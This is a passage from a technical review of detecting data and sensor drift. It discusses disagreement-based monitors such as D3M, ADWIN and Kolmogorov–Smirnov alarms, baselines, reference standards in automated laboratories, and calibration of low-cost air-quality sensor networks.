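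The result over time is the better evidence that D3M can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, because the other methods failed there. But it covers only one harmless change, and a less sensitive monitor would also have raised no alarm. A stronger test would include a harmful change about as subtle as the harmless one. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't examine changes in laboratory equipment separately, so their results don't show how D3M responds to them.

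A hospital that checked one batch every day at a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 18 false alarms a year. Methods for continuous monitoring address this problem.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealized version of D3M that searches through every model with a low error on familiar data and finds the one that disagrees most. The actual method samples only some of these models and may include others that don't fit the familiar data well. The proofs cover tasks with two possible answers and assume that each batch is a random sample. They also assume that the correct answer for any input stays the same, which rules out relation change.

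Under these assumptions, if the deployed model makes more mistakes on new patients, the search can find at least one model that disagrees with it more often than before. The proof relies on the rule that gives the correct answers being one of the models the search can find. Each added mistake is also a disagreement with this rule.

The reverse, that a rise in disagreement means lost accuracy, is much harder to prove, because the deployed model may still be right when another model disagrees with it. Nguyen and colleagues show that accuracy must have fallen if disagreement with some accurate model rises by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is a limit on the models' error on familiar data, and κ is a limit on how far the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, which is less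 than the required rise. No actual shift can meet the condition, so the proof never establishes that an alarm means lost accuracy.

The low false-alarm guarantee is similarly limited to changes after which no accurate model disagrees with the deployed one more than before. If other accurate models can disagree with it more, the change is harmful by the theory's definition, even if the deployed model remains as accurate as before, and D3M may raise an alarm.

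D3M can also miss a harmful change if the deployed model was poor to begin with. Suppose two alternative models have acceptable errors on familiar data. The first disagrees with the deployed model on 20% of old patients and 10% of new ones, and the second on 5% of old patients and 15% of new ones. The second model's disagreement has tripled, but the maximum disagreement has fallen from 20% to 15%, so D3M raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the detection rate is not much higher than the false-alarm rate. Their remedy is to train a more accurate model, which leaves fewer alternatives that disagree on familiar patients.

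### A recalibrated laboratory analyser

Recalibrating an instrument can break the assumption that each reading keeps the same correct answer. Suppose patients need urgent review if their blood lactate exceeds 4.0 units. While a hospital collected its training data, the analyser read 10% too high, so the model learned to flag readings above 4.4. After a technician corrects the analyser, some readings have a different correct answer, as in the cold store, and the model misses patients with lactate between 4.0 and 4.4.

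If the limit varies from 4.3 to 4.5 across the plausible versions of the model, the versions disagree only about readings in that range. This ignores D3M's random picking of answers. Before the correction, these readings came from patients with true levels of about 3.9 to 4.1, but afterwards they come from patients with true levels of 4.3 to 4.5, who are rarer.

| Among 1,000 patients | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
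|---|---|---|
| Patients about whom the versions disagree | 20 | 15 |
| Patients missed because of the recalibration | 0 | 35 |

The recalibration makes the model miss 35 patients, while the number of patients the models disagree about falls by a quarter. D3M raises an alarm only when disagreement is high, so it would not raise one here. An alarm for unusually low disagreement might catch this case, but disagreement would fall in the same way if the hospital simply admitted healthier patients.

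Drift in the other direction could raise disagreement. If a correct analyser began to read 10% high, the ensemble's members would disagree about patients with lower true lactate levels, who are more common. Whether the alarm sounds would then depend on how many patients are near the limit, not on how many the model gets wrong.

Disagreement is more likely to reveal the recalibration if the model has many inputs. Other blood tests often change along with lactate, and the recalibration would alter their usual relationship to it. Versions of the model that rely on different tests might then disagree, as models did in the example where only one of two thermometers drifted. Disagreement is even more likely with tissue slides, because a new stain changes thousands of pixel values at once. This may be why D3M could detect the new hospital from as few as ten images.

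## Raising alarms on a continuous data stream

A monitor on a working instrument has to repeat its check for months, and each check could raise a false alarm. Statisticians who study data streams have standard methods for turning a series of scores into an alarm. They designed most of these methods to monitor a model's errors, but engineers can also apply them to ensemble disagreement. For example, *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (2024) describes feeding the variance across an ensemble of networks into two such detectors, ADWIN and KSWIN.

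### From scores to an alarm

An alarm needs a window of recent scores, a baseline to compare it with, a test statistic that measures the difference, and a threshold for that statistic. Suppose an ensemble produces one disagreement score a minute and an operator averages the scores hourly. A month of good operation gives 720 hourly averages, 99% of them below 0.08. The operator sets the threshold at 0.08, much as D3M takes its threshold from a percentile of familiar batches.

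The length of the window determines which changes the alarm can catch. If a fault raises disagreement by 0.3 for ten minutes, the hourly average rises by 0.05 but the daily average by only 0.002. A longer window averages out more noise, so it is better at revealing a small, lasting rise. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) likewise note in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* that large windows can miss rapid changes and small windows can miss gradual ones.

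In this example, 1% of normal windows raise an alarm. At 24 windows a day, that is about one false alarm every four days, or 88 a year. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 82%. To average only one a year, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 8,760 windows, and a baseline of 720 windows is too short to estimate the threshold for that rate.

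Requiring two high windows in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 14 months but delay each alarm by another hour. This figure also assumes that hours are independent. If humid weather raises disagreement for a whole afternoon, a second high window adds little evidence.

### ADWIN and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which chooses the window's length from the data. It works as follows:

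1. Add the newest score to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their averages. Repeat this for different splits.
3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold for any split, raise an alarm and discard the older part.
4. Otherwise keep the whole window and wait for the next score.

For scores between 0 and 1, the same authors' *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams* gives the threshold as

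ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m)

Here n is the number of scores in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. With 500 scores in each part and δ = 0.002, the averages must differ by 0.12. (The inequality behind the guarantee strictly requires half this m, which raises the threshold to 0.17.)

The limit applies to each step, so with one score a minute it allows up to 2.9 false alarms a day, although the real rate is usually far lower. It also assumes that the scores are independent, but successive instrument readings seldom are.

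Small changes take much longer to detect. Bifet and Gavaldà show that after t₀ stable readings, ADWIN will very probably detect a sudden change of size d within (8/d²)·ln(4t₀/δ) further readings. Halving the change quadruples this upper limit. After 10,000 stable readings, the limit is about 3,400 readings for a rise of 0.2 and 13,400 for a rise of 0.1.

ADWIN compares only averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares all the scores in two windows:

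1. Pick a value and calculate what share of each window's scores lies at or below it.
2. Find the value at which the two shares differ most.
3. Raise an alarm if this largest gap exceeds a threshold.

If the baseline scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the new ones are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is at 0.4. All of the baseline scores but only a quarter of the new ones are at or below 0.4, so the gap is 0.75. KSWIN, which applies this test to a stream, uses the threshold √(−ln α / n), where n is the number of scores in each window and α is the intended false-alarm rate. At α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.87 for four scores, so a gap of 0.75 doesn't raise an alarm. For 100 scores, the threshold is 0.17.

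Engineers can also run the test on the raw readings, one sensor at a time. With 100 independent sensors and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one would raise a false alarm in 99% of checks. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted rate by the number of tests. In simulations with 100 inputs and about 88,000 readings per window, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* found that the corrected test kept false alarms at 5% and caught every small shift in the averages, but missed 91% to 99% of changes in how the inputs correlated. An ensemble's disagreement could reveal such a change, such as when two thermometers stop matching.

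### Fixed and moving baselines

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in online shopping data, distinguishes a fixed baseline, recorded before any drift, from a moving one, taken from the recent past. A moving baseline can hide slow drift because it shifts along with the data. Suppose weekly average disagreement starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.001 a week as a sensor ages, with random variation of 0.005. The alarm sounds if a week's average exceeds the baseline by 0.02.

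If each week is compared with the week before, the expected difference stays at 0.001, and the chance of an alarm in any week is 0.36%, compared with 0.23% if the sensor were not ageing. Disagreement could double within a year without an alarm. With the first week as a fixed baseline, the expected difference reaches the threshold after 20 weeks.

ADWIN falls between the two. Its window keeps growing until ADWIN finds a change, so a slow rise can accumulate inside it. For a steady rise, the averages of the older and newer parts differ by half the total rise, wherever the split falls. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, give an example in which the true mean moves from 0 to 10, but the averages of the two halves of the window differ by only about 5. They argue more generally that the drift one perceives depends on how one divides the data. Once ADWIN raises an alarm,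 it discards the older scores, and the drifted level becomes the new baseline.

A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because it can raise false alarms when disagreement changes with the seasons. Suppose humidity affects the sensors, so disagreement varies smoothly between 0.05 in January and 0.09 in July, but the predictions remain accurate all year. With a January baseline and the same margin of 0.02, the alarm would sound for half of every year.

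A moving baseline doesn't always solve this problem. *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025) reports that when the mean of a simulated stream rose and fell periodically, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised very many alarms even though the reference window moved. If the windows are short compared with the cycle, one may cover a peak and the next a trough. An operator could instead compare each month with the same month in a fixed reference year, but this requires a full year of data from an instrument in good condition.

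### Whether better uncertainty gives better alarms

Winter and colleagues also tested six streams besides the San Diego gas data. These were electricity prices, time-lapse images under changing weather, and four sets of optical recordings of flying insects with artificial drift. They used the same procedure on all seven streams to compare five methods: a single network, dropout, an ensemble of three networks, SWAG, and a method that removes weak internal signals from a single network. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficients with retraining for the six other streams.

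| Stream | Single network | Ensemble | SWAG | SWAG, evenly spaced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.419 | 0.346 |
| Time-lapse images | 0.537 | 0.527 | 0.540 | 0.555 |
| Insects, abrupt | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.514 | 0.459 |
| Insects, incremental | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Insects, incremental and abrupt | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.445 | 0.483 |
| Insects, incremental and recurring | 0.253 | 0.236 | 0.302 | 0.344 |

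SWAG clearly had the best confidence calibration on six of the seven streams, but this brought little benefit. All five methods had average scores between 0.417 and 0.426 across the seven streams. The ensemble beat the single network only on the gas data and took more than twice as long to run.

Winter and colleagues also varied ADWIN's δ between streams, from 0.1 for gas and two of the insect streams to 10⁻²⁰ for the time-lapse images. Even the smallest δ led to more than 40 retrainings. The threshold formula helps to explain this, because δ appears only inside a logarithm under a square root. For a window of 1,000 scores, lowering δ from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁰ only slightly more than doubles the threshold. An engineer with a new instrument would have to choose δ without knowing how the stream will behave.

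These scores measure how useful the retraining was, not how well the alarms matched real changes. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that detectors that raise alarms more often tend to score better, up to a point, simply because the model trains on recent data more often. Testing detection directly requires streams in which the times of the changes are known.

### Flipping labels in ensembles of 100 learners

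*Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) used 12 artificial streams of this kind, each with 90,000 examples and five changes, either abrupt or gradual. It compared ensembles of 100 small neural networks with ensembles of 100 incremental decision trees, which grow as examples arrive.

Their method provokes disagreement, as Detectron does, but trains ensemble members on deliberately altered labels. For each new batch, it proceeds as follows:

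1. Split the batch into two consecutive windows, Q and R.
2. Let the ensemble predict a label for every example. With two classes, flip labels separately for different members to push them towards different answers.
3. Make two copies of the ensemble. Train one on the flipped labels for Q and the other on those for R, while keeping both consistent with past data.
4. For every pair of members in each copy, calculate the share of examples on which their labels differ.
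5. Compare the two sets of shares with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and raise an alarm if they differ significantly.

If past data firmly determine the answers in window Q but not in window R, the ensemble members can learn the flipped labels more easily in R and will disagree more there. Q immediately precedes R, so the baseline moves with the stream, and a slow drift may affect both windows almost equally.

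The test may also be oversensitive. An ensemble of 100 members has 4,950 pairs. For that many independent values, KSWIN's formula gives a threshold of 0.02 at α = 0.05. But the pairs share members, so their values are not independent. For 100 independent values, the threshold would be 0.17.

### Detection delays and false alarms

Sá Neves and colleagues counted an alarm as false unless it came within 7,500 examples after an abrupt change or 9,000 after a gradual one. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) propose a similar rule in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* and call any further alarms within the allowed period "repeated" rather than false.

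The table gives the average delay, measured in examples, with the number of false alarms in brackets. In the SEA and hyperplane streams, the boundary between the classes moves. In the RBF stream, the clusters that produce the inputs move.

| Detector | SEA, abrupt | SEA, gradual | Hyperplane, abrupt | Hyperplane, gradual | RBF, abrupt | RBF, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, networks | 365 (1) | 843 (3) | 490 (0) | 2,187 (1) | 910 (4) | 1,383 (4) |
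| Disagreement, trees | 2,025 (0) | 1,167 (4) | 2,000 (18) | 2,467 (2) | 2,840 (12) | 1,333 (15) |
| IBDD (inputs only) | 86 (113) | 254 (39) | 64 (108) | 232 (31) | 60 (147) | 139 (52) |
| OCDD (inputs only) | 149 (190) | 249 (71) | 153 (190) | 249 (71) | 188 (182) | 76 (71) |
| ADWIN (true labels) | 320 (2) | 4,017 (1) | 360 (3) | 3,600 (2) | 1,533 (5) | 3,733 (1) |
| HDDM-A (true labels) | 71 (0) | 1,648 (0) | 61 (2) | 1,710 (0) | 1,781 (8) | 3,589 (3) |

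Across these three streams and three similar ones, the networks took 842 examples on average to detect an abrupt change and raised 7 false alarms in total, while the trees took 2,052 examples and raised 58. The gap in delay was smaller on gradual changes, which the networks detected after 1,648 examples and the trees after 2,250. On these changes, the networks raised 12 false alarms and the trees 36.

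The detectors that used only the inputs were usually the fastest, but their speed is misleading. About 52,500 examples in each abrupt stream fell outside the permitted periods, so OCDD's 190 false alarms on the SEA stream came about once every 276 examples. An alarm that sounded every 276 examples regardless of the data would sound an average of 138 examples after a change, close to OCDD's delay of 149. For an instrument taking one reading a minute, IBDD's 113 false alarms on the same stream would amount to about three a day.

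Detectors that used true labels had few false alarms, and HDDM-A, which tests for a rise in the average error, detected abrupt changes in the class boundary very quickly. The networks' disagreement did better on gradual changes in the SEA and RBF streams, although with slightly more false alarms. The published comparison includes only delays and false alarms, so a detector that missed some changes could still appear fast.

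The label-based detectors also received each correct label immediately. In *What Changed?* (2026), delaying labels by 1,000 and 2,000 samples postponed the detection of relation change by exactly those amounts but did not affect the detection of input shift. With labels 1,000 examples late, HDDM-A's detection delay on the abrupt SEA stream would therefore grow from 71 examples to about 1,071, longer than the networks' 365.

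However, the networks may have benefited from true labels too. In the standard SEA and hyperplane streams, only the relation between inputs and labels changes, and no fixed rule applied to the inputs can detect that. But the team evaluated the models prequentially, which normally means a model predicts each example and then trains on its true label. If the ensembles kept learning this way, their predicted labels would have changed after each drift and passed information about the true labels to the detector. An ensemble trained once and then left unchanged would not have this help.

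### Why the trees did worse

Sá Neves and colleagues attribute the trees' poor results to rigidity. A network can adjust all its weights in response to a few examples, whereas an incremental tree changes mainly by splitting a leaf, which requires strong evidence. According to Bifet and Gavaldà, a leaf in a Hoeffding tree, the basic type, splits only if the best feature beats the second best by more than √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n) after n examples. R is the range of the measure used to compare features, which is 1 for two classes. With an advantage of 0.1 and δ at one in ten million, a leaf needs about 806 examples.

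Existing leaves can also be slow to change their predictions. If a leaf predicts the most common class among its examples and has received 900 of class A and 100 of class B, it keeps predicting A until it receives more than 800 further examples of B. A short window of flipped labels may therefore leave most trees' predictions unchanged, whether or not the data have drifted.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The team did not measure how many flipped labels each kind of model learned, and trees and networks differ in many other ways. One of the three tree types, the Extremely Fast Decision Tree, can revise earlier splits. If rigidity was the cause, that type should do better than the other two, but the team reports only one set of results for all the trees, so we can't check.

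The choice of model can also strongly affect detectors that do not use disagreement. Iovine and colleagues ran DDM, a detector based on true labels, on one gradually changing stream. False alarms were on average 238,456 examples apart when the errors came from a simple probabilistic classifier and 1,408 apart when they came from a Hoeffding tree. Some of the trees' false alarms in the disagreement test might therefore have causes unrelated to the label flipping.

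The result is consistent with the random forest's good performance on ageing gas sensors. Jourdan and colleagues trained that forest once and tracked its average confidence, so its trees didn't need to learn anything new. A fixed tree can send a drifted reading to a different leaf and change its vote immediately, but the label-flipping method works only if the trees can also change what they have learned.

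## Reference measurements and recalibration after an alarm

Ensemble disagreement alone often can't identify a faulty instrument, and it may miss drift that the instruments share. Measuring something whose true value the operator already knows helps with both problems. Automated laboratories and air-quality networks illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of such checks.

### Checks in automated laboratories

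In an automated laboratory, an optimizer often chooses the next experiment from the results so far. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review published in November 2026, hold that engineers must detect drift from measurements and not infer it from the optimizer's confidence. Confidence estimates can rest on the assumption that old and new data are interchangeable. This assumption fails when the apparatus changes, and also when the optimizer itself selects what to measure. The review recommends the following procedure:

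1. Before the run, declare what will trigger a halt, such as a limit on the error in reading a standard.
2. Mix standards (samples of known value), blanks (samples without the substance of interest) and controls (samples with an expected result) among the ordinary samples.
3. If the trigger fires, pause the optimizer and quarantine all data since the last valid check.
4. Recalibrate, then measure the references again before resuming.
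5. Report which records were invalid and whether the conclusions change without them.

Each check covers only part of the process. If a robot dispenses 188 microlitres instead of 200, a ready-made standard placed in the detector will still read correctly, but weighing the dispensed liquid would reveal the fault. The procedure is a recommendation, and Xu and colleagues did not test how much drift it catches.

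Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-SIMS*, applied similar rules to a mass spectrometer that removes material from a film to analyse it. The same spot cannot be measured twice, so before the run the team reserved spare locations, and it also fixed the quality criteria and permitted corrections. If a quality measure left its permitted range, an AI agent multiplied the relevant setting by the ratio of the measured value to the target and measured again at a spare location. In a session of 35 measurements over 8.1 hours, the agent made three corrections under these rules. It also diagnosed a disturbance in the instrument's source that the rules did not cover.

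Some triggers don't require measuring a standard. The automated chemistry laboratory in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) halts after five failed outcomes in a row, because such a streak suggests a broken instrument. But if 40% of ordinary experiments fail independently, any given five will all fail about 1% of the time, and an optimizer that keeps choosing similar experiments will produce streaks more often. The spectrum can help distinguish a failed experiment from a broken instrument. When one experiment gave no product, the spectrum was flat where the product's signal should have been but had a strong signal elsewhere, so the instrument was evidently detecting something and the zero was probably real.

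### Setting a control limit

Suppose that once a week two sensors measure a standard whose true value is 10. The noise in a reading has a standard deviation of 0.5, and both sensors drift upwards together by 0.1 a week. The operator sets the control limit at three standard deviations, so a single reading raises an alarm if it is off by 1.5 or more. Averaging four readings halves the noise to 0.25 and lowers the limit to 0.75.

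The last column of the table gives the disagreement in the two-thermometer model with α = 0.1. It comes entirely from noise, because the sensors' offsets are always equal.

| Week | Expected reading | Reaches 11.5 (single reading)? | Reaches 10.75 (average of four)? | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | No | No | 0.05 |
| 7 | 10.7 | No | No | 0.05 |
| 8 | 10.8 | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| 14 | 11.4 | No | Yes | 0.05 |
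| 15 | 11.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.05 |

Noise can push a reading over the limit earlier. With independent noise, the chance that at least one alarm has sounded passes 50% in week 11 for single readings and in week 7 for averages of four. Without drift, either limit would cause a false alarm about once every seven years.

An operator who takes one reading a week can also detect drift sooner by fitting a straight line to all the errors measured since the last calibration. If the sensors were correct at that calibration, the line can start from zero error. The expected slope exceeds three times its standard error in week 9, almost as early as with four readings a week.

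The example also shows a weakness in the quarantine rule. If the alarm sounds in week 8, the last check that passed was in week 7, when the sensors already read 0.7 too high. Quarantining only the data from that last week leaves all the earlier errors in the record. A passed check only means that the error was probably below the limit, so the operator should also use the trend in past checks to correct or discard older readings.

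*Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs* (2026) measured the trade-off between missed drift and unnecessary recalibration. After a simulated 25% drift, a single check run with a strict limit often missed the change, and later tests wrongly rejected 17% to 26% of correct programs. Pooling two check runs and loosening the limit reduced wrong rejections to at most 0.8%. The looser limit also caused unnecessary recalibrations in up to 4% of periods without drift and up to 24% of periods with a harmless 10% drift. The study changed the number of runs and the limit together, so the improvement does not come from the second run alone.

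Making two check runs every 50 tests added only four program runs to a campaign of 100 tests, raising the total from 108 to 112. Each recalibration added another eight runs.

### Placing air-quality sensors beside a reference station

Checks cost far more when the sensors are spread across a city. *Low-Cost Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring and Sensor Calibration* (Concas, Mineraud and colleagues, 2021) reports that a professional monitoring station can cost hundreds of thousands to a million dollars, while low-cost sensors cost less than $10,000. Recalibrating a low-cost sensor improves its accuracy for up to two weeks. If each sensor were recalibrated every two weeks, a network of 45 would need about three recalibrations a day.

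The usual calibration method is to place the sensor beside a reference station, fit a formula that converts its readings to the station's, and move it to its final site. *Veli* (2025) notes that a short stay beside the station captures little of the seasonal variation and that a single initial calibration does not account for later drift. Sensors are hard to recalibrate once they are in place, so drift often goes uncorrected.

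In *Geographically Weighted Regression for Air Quality Low-Cost Sensor Calibration*, Poggi, Portier and Thulliez (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost without a reference station at the site. They used nitrogen dioxide readings from nine sensors in Antwerp, each beside its own reference station. One of their methods fits a separate formula for every point on the map and gives nearby stations more weight. A station 1.46 kilometres away gets a weight of 0.61, and one 3 kilometres away gets 0.12. To test the method, they left out each station in turn and predicted its readings from the others.

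| Source of the calibration | Average error (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|
| Station beside the sensor | 8.6 |
| One station elsewhere, at a similar kind of site | 10.8 |
| The other eight stations, weighted by distance | 12.2 |

Simply choosing a similar site worked better on average than using the weighted map. Because the training and test days alternated within the same eight months, the errors measure how well calibration carries over to another place, but not how long it lasts.

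A calibration trained in one city can fail in another. Yin, Gersey and Zhang (2025), in *In-field Calibration of Low-Cost Sensors through XGBoost & Aggregate Sensor Data*, trained boosted decision trees on fine-particle readings and locations in Antwerp. The model's error was 5.2 micrograms per cubic metre in Antwerp and 251 in Oslo. Further training on data from Oslo's reference stations reduced the Oslo error to 6.5. However, the paper lists the reference reading among the model's inputs. If the model did receive it, the low errors would not apply to places without a station.

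### Spreading calibration through a network

Mobile reference instruments can be taken to sensors in the field, but they are expensive and awkward to move. Kampala, Uganda, instead uses cheap sensors on motorbike taxis as an intermediate link between reference instruments and fixed sensors. Drivers pass or park next to the fixed sensors, usually for less than 90 minutes.

The simplest way to use these meetings is multi-hop calibration. Suppose a taxi's sensor reads 40 beside a reference station that reads 50, so its readings need multiplying by 1.25. The taxi's sensor then reads 32 beside a fixed sensor that reads 50. The taxi's corrected reading is 40, so the fixed sensor's readings need multiplying by 0.8. Errors build up along the chain. If each comparison has an independent error of 10%, the result after two hops has an error of about 14%.

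*Modelling calibration uncertainty in networks of environmental sensors* (Smith, Ross and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model that uses every meeting between sensors at once. The model treats each sensor's correction factor as changing smoothly over time, combines evidence from many routes through the network, and estimates how uncertain each factor is. The Kampala network had 2 reference stations, 4 taxi sensors and 45 fixed low-cost sensors.

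To test the methods, the researchers treated one reference station as an uncalibrated sensor and multiplied its readings by a factor that rose from 1 to 1.83 over 69 days. The methods had to recover this artificial drift using the other station and the occasions when sensors were near each other.

| Method | Average error with artificial drift (micrograms per cubic metre) | Average error for a real low-cost sensor |
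|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.7 | 15.1 |
| Multi-hop | 8.7 | 16.1 |
| Statistical model | 5.5 | 14.9 |

The statistical model more than halved the error from the artificial drift, even though Smith and colleagues had tuned the multi-hop method on the test data. The last column comes from a new sensor that read only about 6% too low, so neither method had much to correct. The model improved the readings by about 1.5%, and multi-hop calibration made them worse. The evidence that the network can correct large drift is therefore good, but it comes from drift that the team added.

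Smith and colleagues also describe an error that meetings between cheap sensors can't reveal. If all the sensors underestimate smoke from burning tyres, they will still agree with one another wherever tyres burn. Only a reference instrument in such an area would expose the error, so the team recommends spreading the few reference stations across different kinds of neighbourhood.

### Combining disagreement with reference error

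An operator who has both ensemble disagreement and reference error can narrow down the cause of a problem. Reference error is the ensemble's error when the instrument measures a standard. The table below lists disagreement on ordinary samples as high or low relative to its baseline.

| Disagreement | Reference error | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No sign of a fault | Continue, and vary the standards |
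| High | Low | Unfamiliar samples, or sensor drifts that cancel | Compare each sensor with the standard separately |
| Low | High | Common drift, or a faulty standard | Measure a second standard, then recalibrate |
| High | High | One drifting sensor, or a fault that distorts the signal | Find the faulty sensor, then repair or recalibrate it |

Measuring the ensemble's disagreement on a reference standard also helps distinguish a change in the samples from a change in the instrument. If disagreement has risen on ordinary samples but not on the standard, the samples have probably changed. If it has risen on both, the instrument is the more likely cause.

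An instrument can be faulty even when both signals are low. A check against a single standard may not reveal a gain error, and a clean standard may not reproduce the interference found in real samples. For example, Kampala's sensors could pass a test with ordinary dust and still misread tyre smoke.

deSouza, Barkjohn and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of degradation in low-cost particulate matter sensors*, provide a rare comparison of both signals in the field, although their disagreement is between duplicate sensors and not between models. Each PurpleAir monitor they studied contains two identical particle sensors. They flagged an hourly reading if the two differed by more than 5 micrograms per cubic metre and by an unusually large percentage for that monitor. Across 11,932 monitors in the United States, about 4% of readings were flagged after four years of operation.

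Both sensors in a monitor might degrade in the same way, so the team also compared 151 monitors with official instruments within 50 metres, after correcting the readings for humidity.

| Climate | Yearly change in flagged readings (percentage points) | Yearly change in average error (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and dry | +2.09 | +0.08 |
| Hot and humid | +0.34 | −0.92 |

In hot, dry places, the twin sensors disagreed much more often over time, while the average error hardly changed. In hot, humid places, disagreement grew slowly, but the monitors increasingly read too low. A crew relying on disagreement alone would have sent most of its replacements to the drier region.

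The team removed readings flagged for disagreement between the twins before calculating the error, so the second column excludes the errors in those readings. The error is also an average, in which readings that are too high offset those that are too low, and wildfire smoke may have affected the results in dry areas. Even so, the error in humid places grew among the readings that were not flagged.

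### Retraining that silences the alarm

Retraining the ensemble on recent readings after an alarm can remove the disagreement whether or not it corrects the error. Suppose the first of two thermometers starts to read 2 degrees too high, so at a true temperature z the readings are z + 2 and z. An ensemble trained before the fault predicts z + 1 on average, and its members disagree.

If the engineer has no reference values and uses the ensemble's average predictions as labels, the only weights that fit the new data are 0.5 and 0.5. Fully trained members then all predict z + 1, which is still 1 degree too high. With correct labels, the only weights that fit are 0 for the faulty thermometer and 1 for the other, so every member predicts z. Disagreement is zero in both cases, so the engineer needs a reference measurement to distinguish them.

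Labels from a drifting instrument cause the same problem, and could have done so when the Jefferson Lab team retrained its networks on radiation readings. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics* includes a replay in which an automated laboratory adapted to an instrument whose scale was 20% too high or too low. The replay expressed the target in the drifted scale too. If the instrument reads 20% high, a laboratory that appears to hit a target of 100 has produced 83, and measuring success on the same instrument would not reveal the difference.

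An engineer should keep some reference measurements out of retraining and use them to test the new ensemble. If its error on those measurements stays high, the absence of an alarm does not justify resuming operation.

### Recording a new baseline

Recalibration, repair and retraining can change the normal level of disagreement. In the weekly example, sensor noise of 0.5 produced a disagreement of 0.05. If replacement sensors have noise of 1.0, the normal level rises to 0.10, and an old alarm threshold of 0.08 would cause constant false alarms. If they have noise of 0.25, the level falls to 0.025, and the old threshold would delay alarms unnecessarily.

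Retraining can also change how the ensemble responds to faults. In the thermometer example, the faulty readings determine both weights, so fully trained members would no longer disagree if either thermometer drifted again. A new baseline would show the lower normal level of disagreement but would not restore the warning. The engineer can test for this by adding a small artificial offset to one sensor's recorded readings and checking whether disagreement still rises.

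The operator should recalibrate, confirm the result with reference measurements, and only then record the new baseline under ordinary conditions. Otherwise the alarm will treat any remaining fault as normal.

*AEGIS* (2026), a camera-based monitor for robots that dispense liquids, sets a new baseline at the start of every run from the first six wells of the plate, which hold standards, controls or similar reagents. This adapts the monitor to each run's conditions, but it relies on those wells being normal. If a pipette tip is already faulty when the run begins, the fault can enter the baseline. An unusual score stops the robot only if a vision-language model separately confirms the problem.

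### When the reference itself drifts

A standard solution can evaporate or decay, and a reference station can lose its calibration. Suppose a standard labelled 10 has fallen to 9.5. An accurate sensor will read 9.5, and a technician who trusts the label will add 0.5 to all its readings. If the technician adjusts every sensor this way, the sensors will all read 0.5 too high, agree with one another and pass later checks against the same standard.

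Drift in the reference can also hide drift in the sensors. If the sensors drift up by 0.1 a week while the standard's true value falls by 0.1, the sensors keep reading 10 and the control chart stays flat. In a multi-hop network, an error in the reference station would pass to every sensor calibrated from it.

A second standard from an independent source would reveal a change in the first, because the sensor's errors on the two would no longer match. A third standard, or a new certificate from a calibration laboratory, is needed to find out which of the two is wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend storing each standard's certificate and validity period with the data. Later readers can then identify which results relied on a doubtful reference.

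The Kampala test also involved finding drift in a reference station, since the artificial drift was added to one of the city's two stations. The network recovered most of that drift, but only because Smith and colleagues had set the model to treat the other station as correct. If neither station had been marked as correct, the meetings between sensors could have shown that the two stations' readings were diverging, but not which station had drifted.
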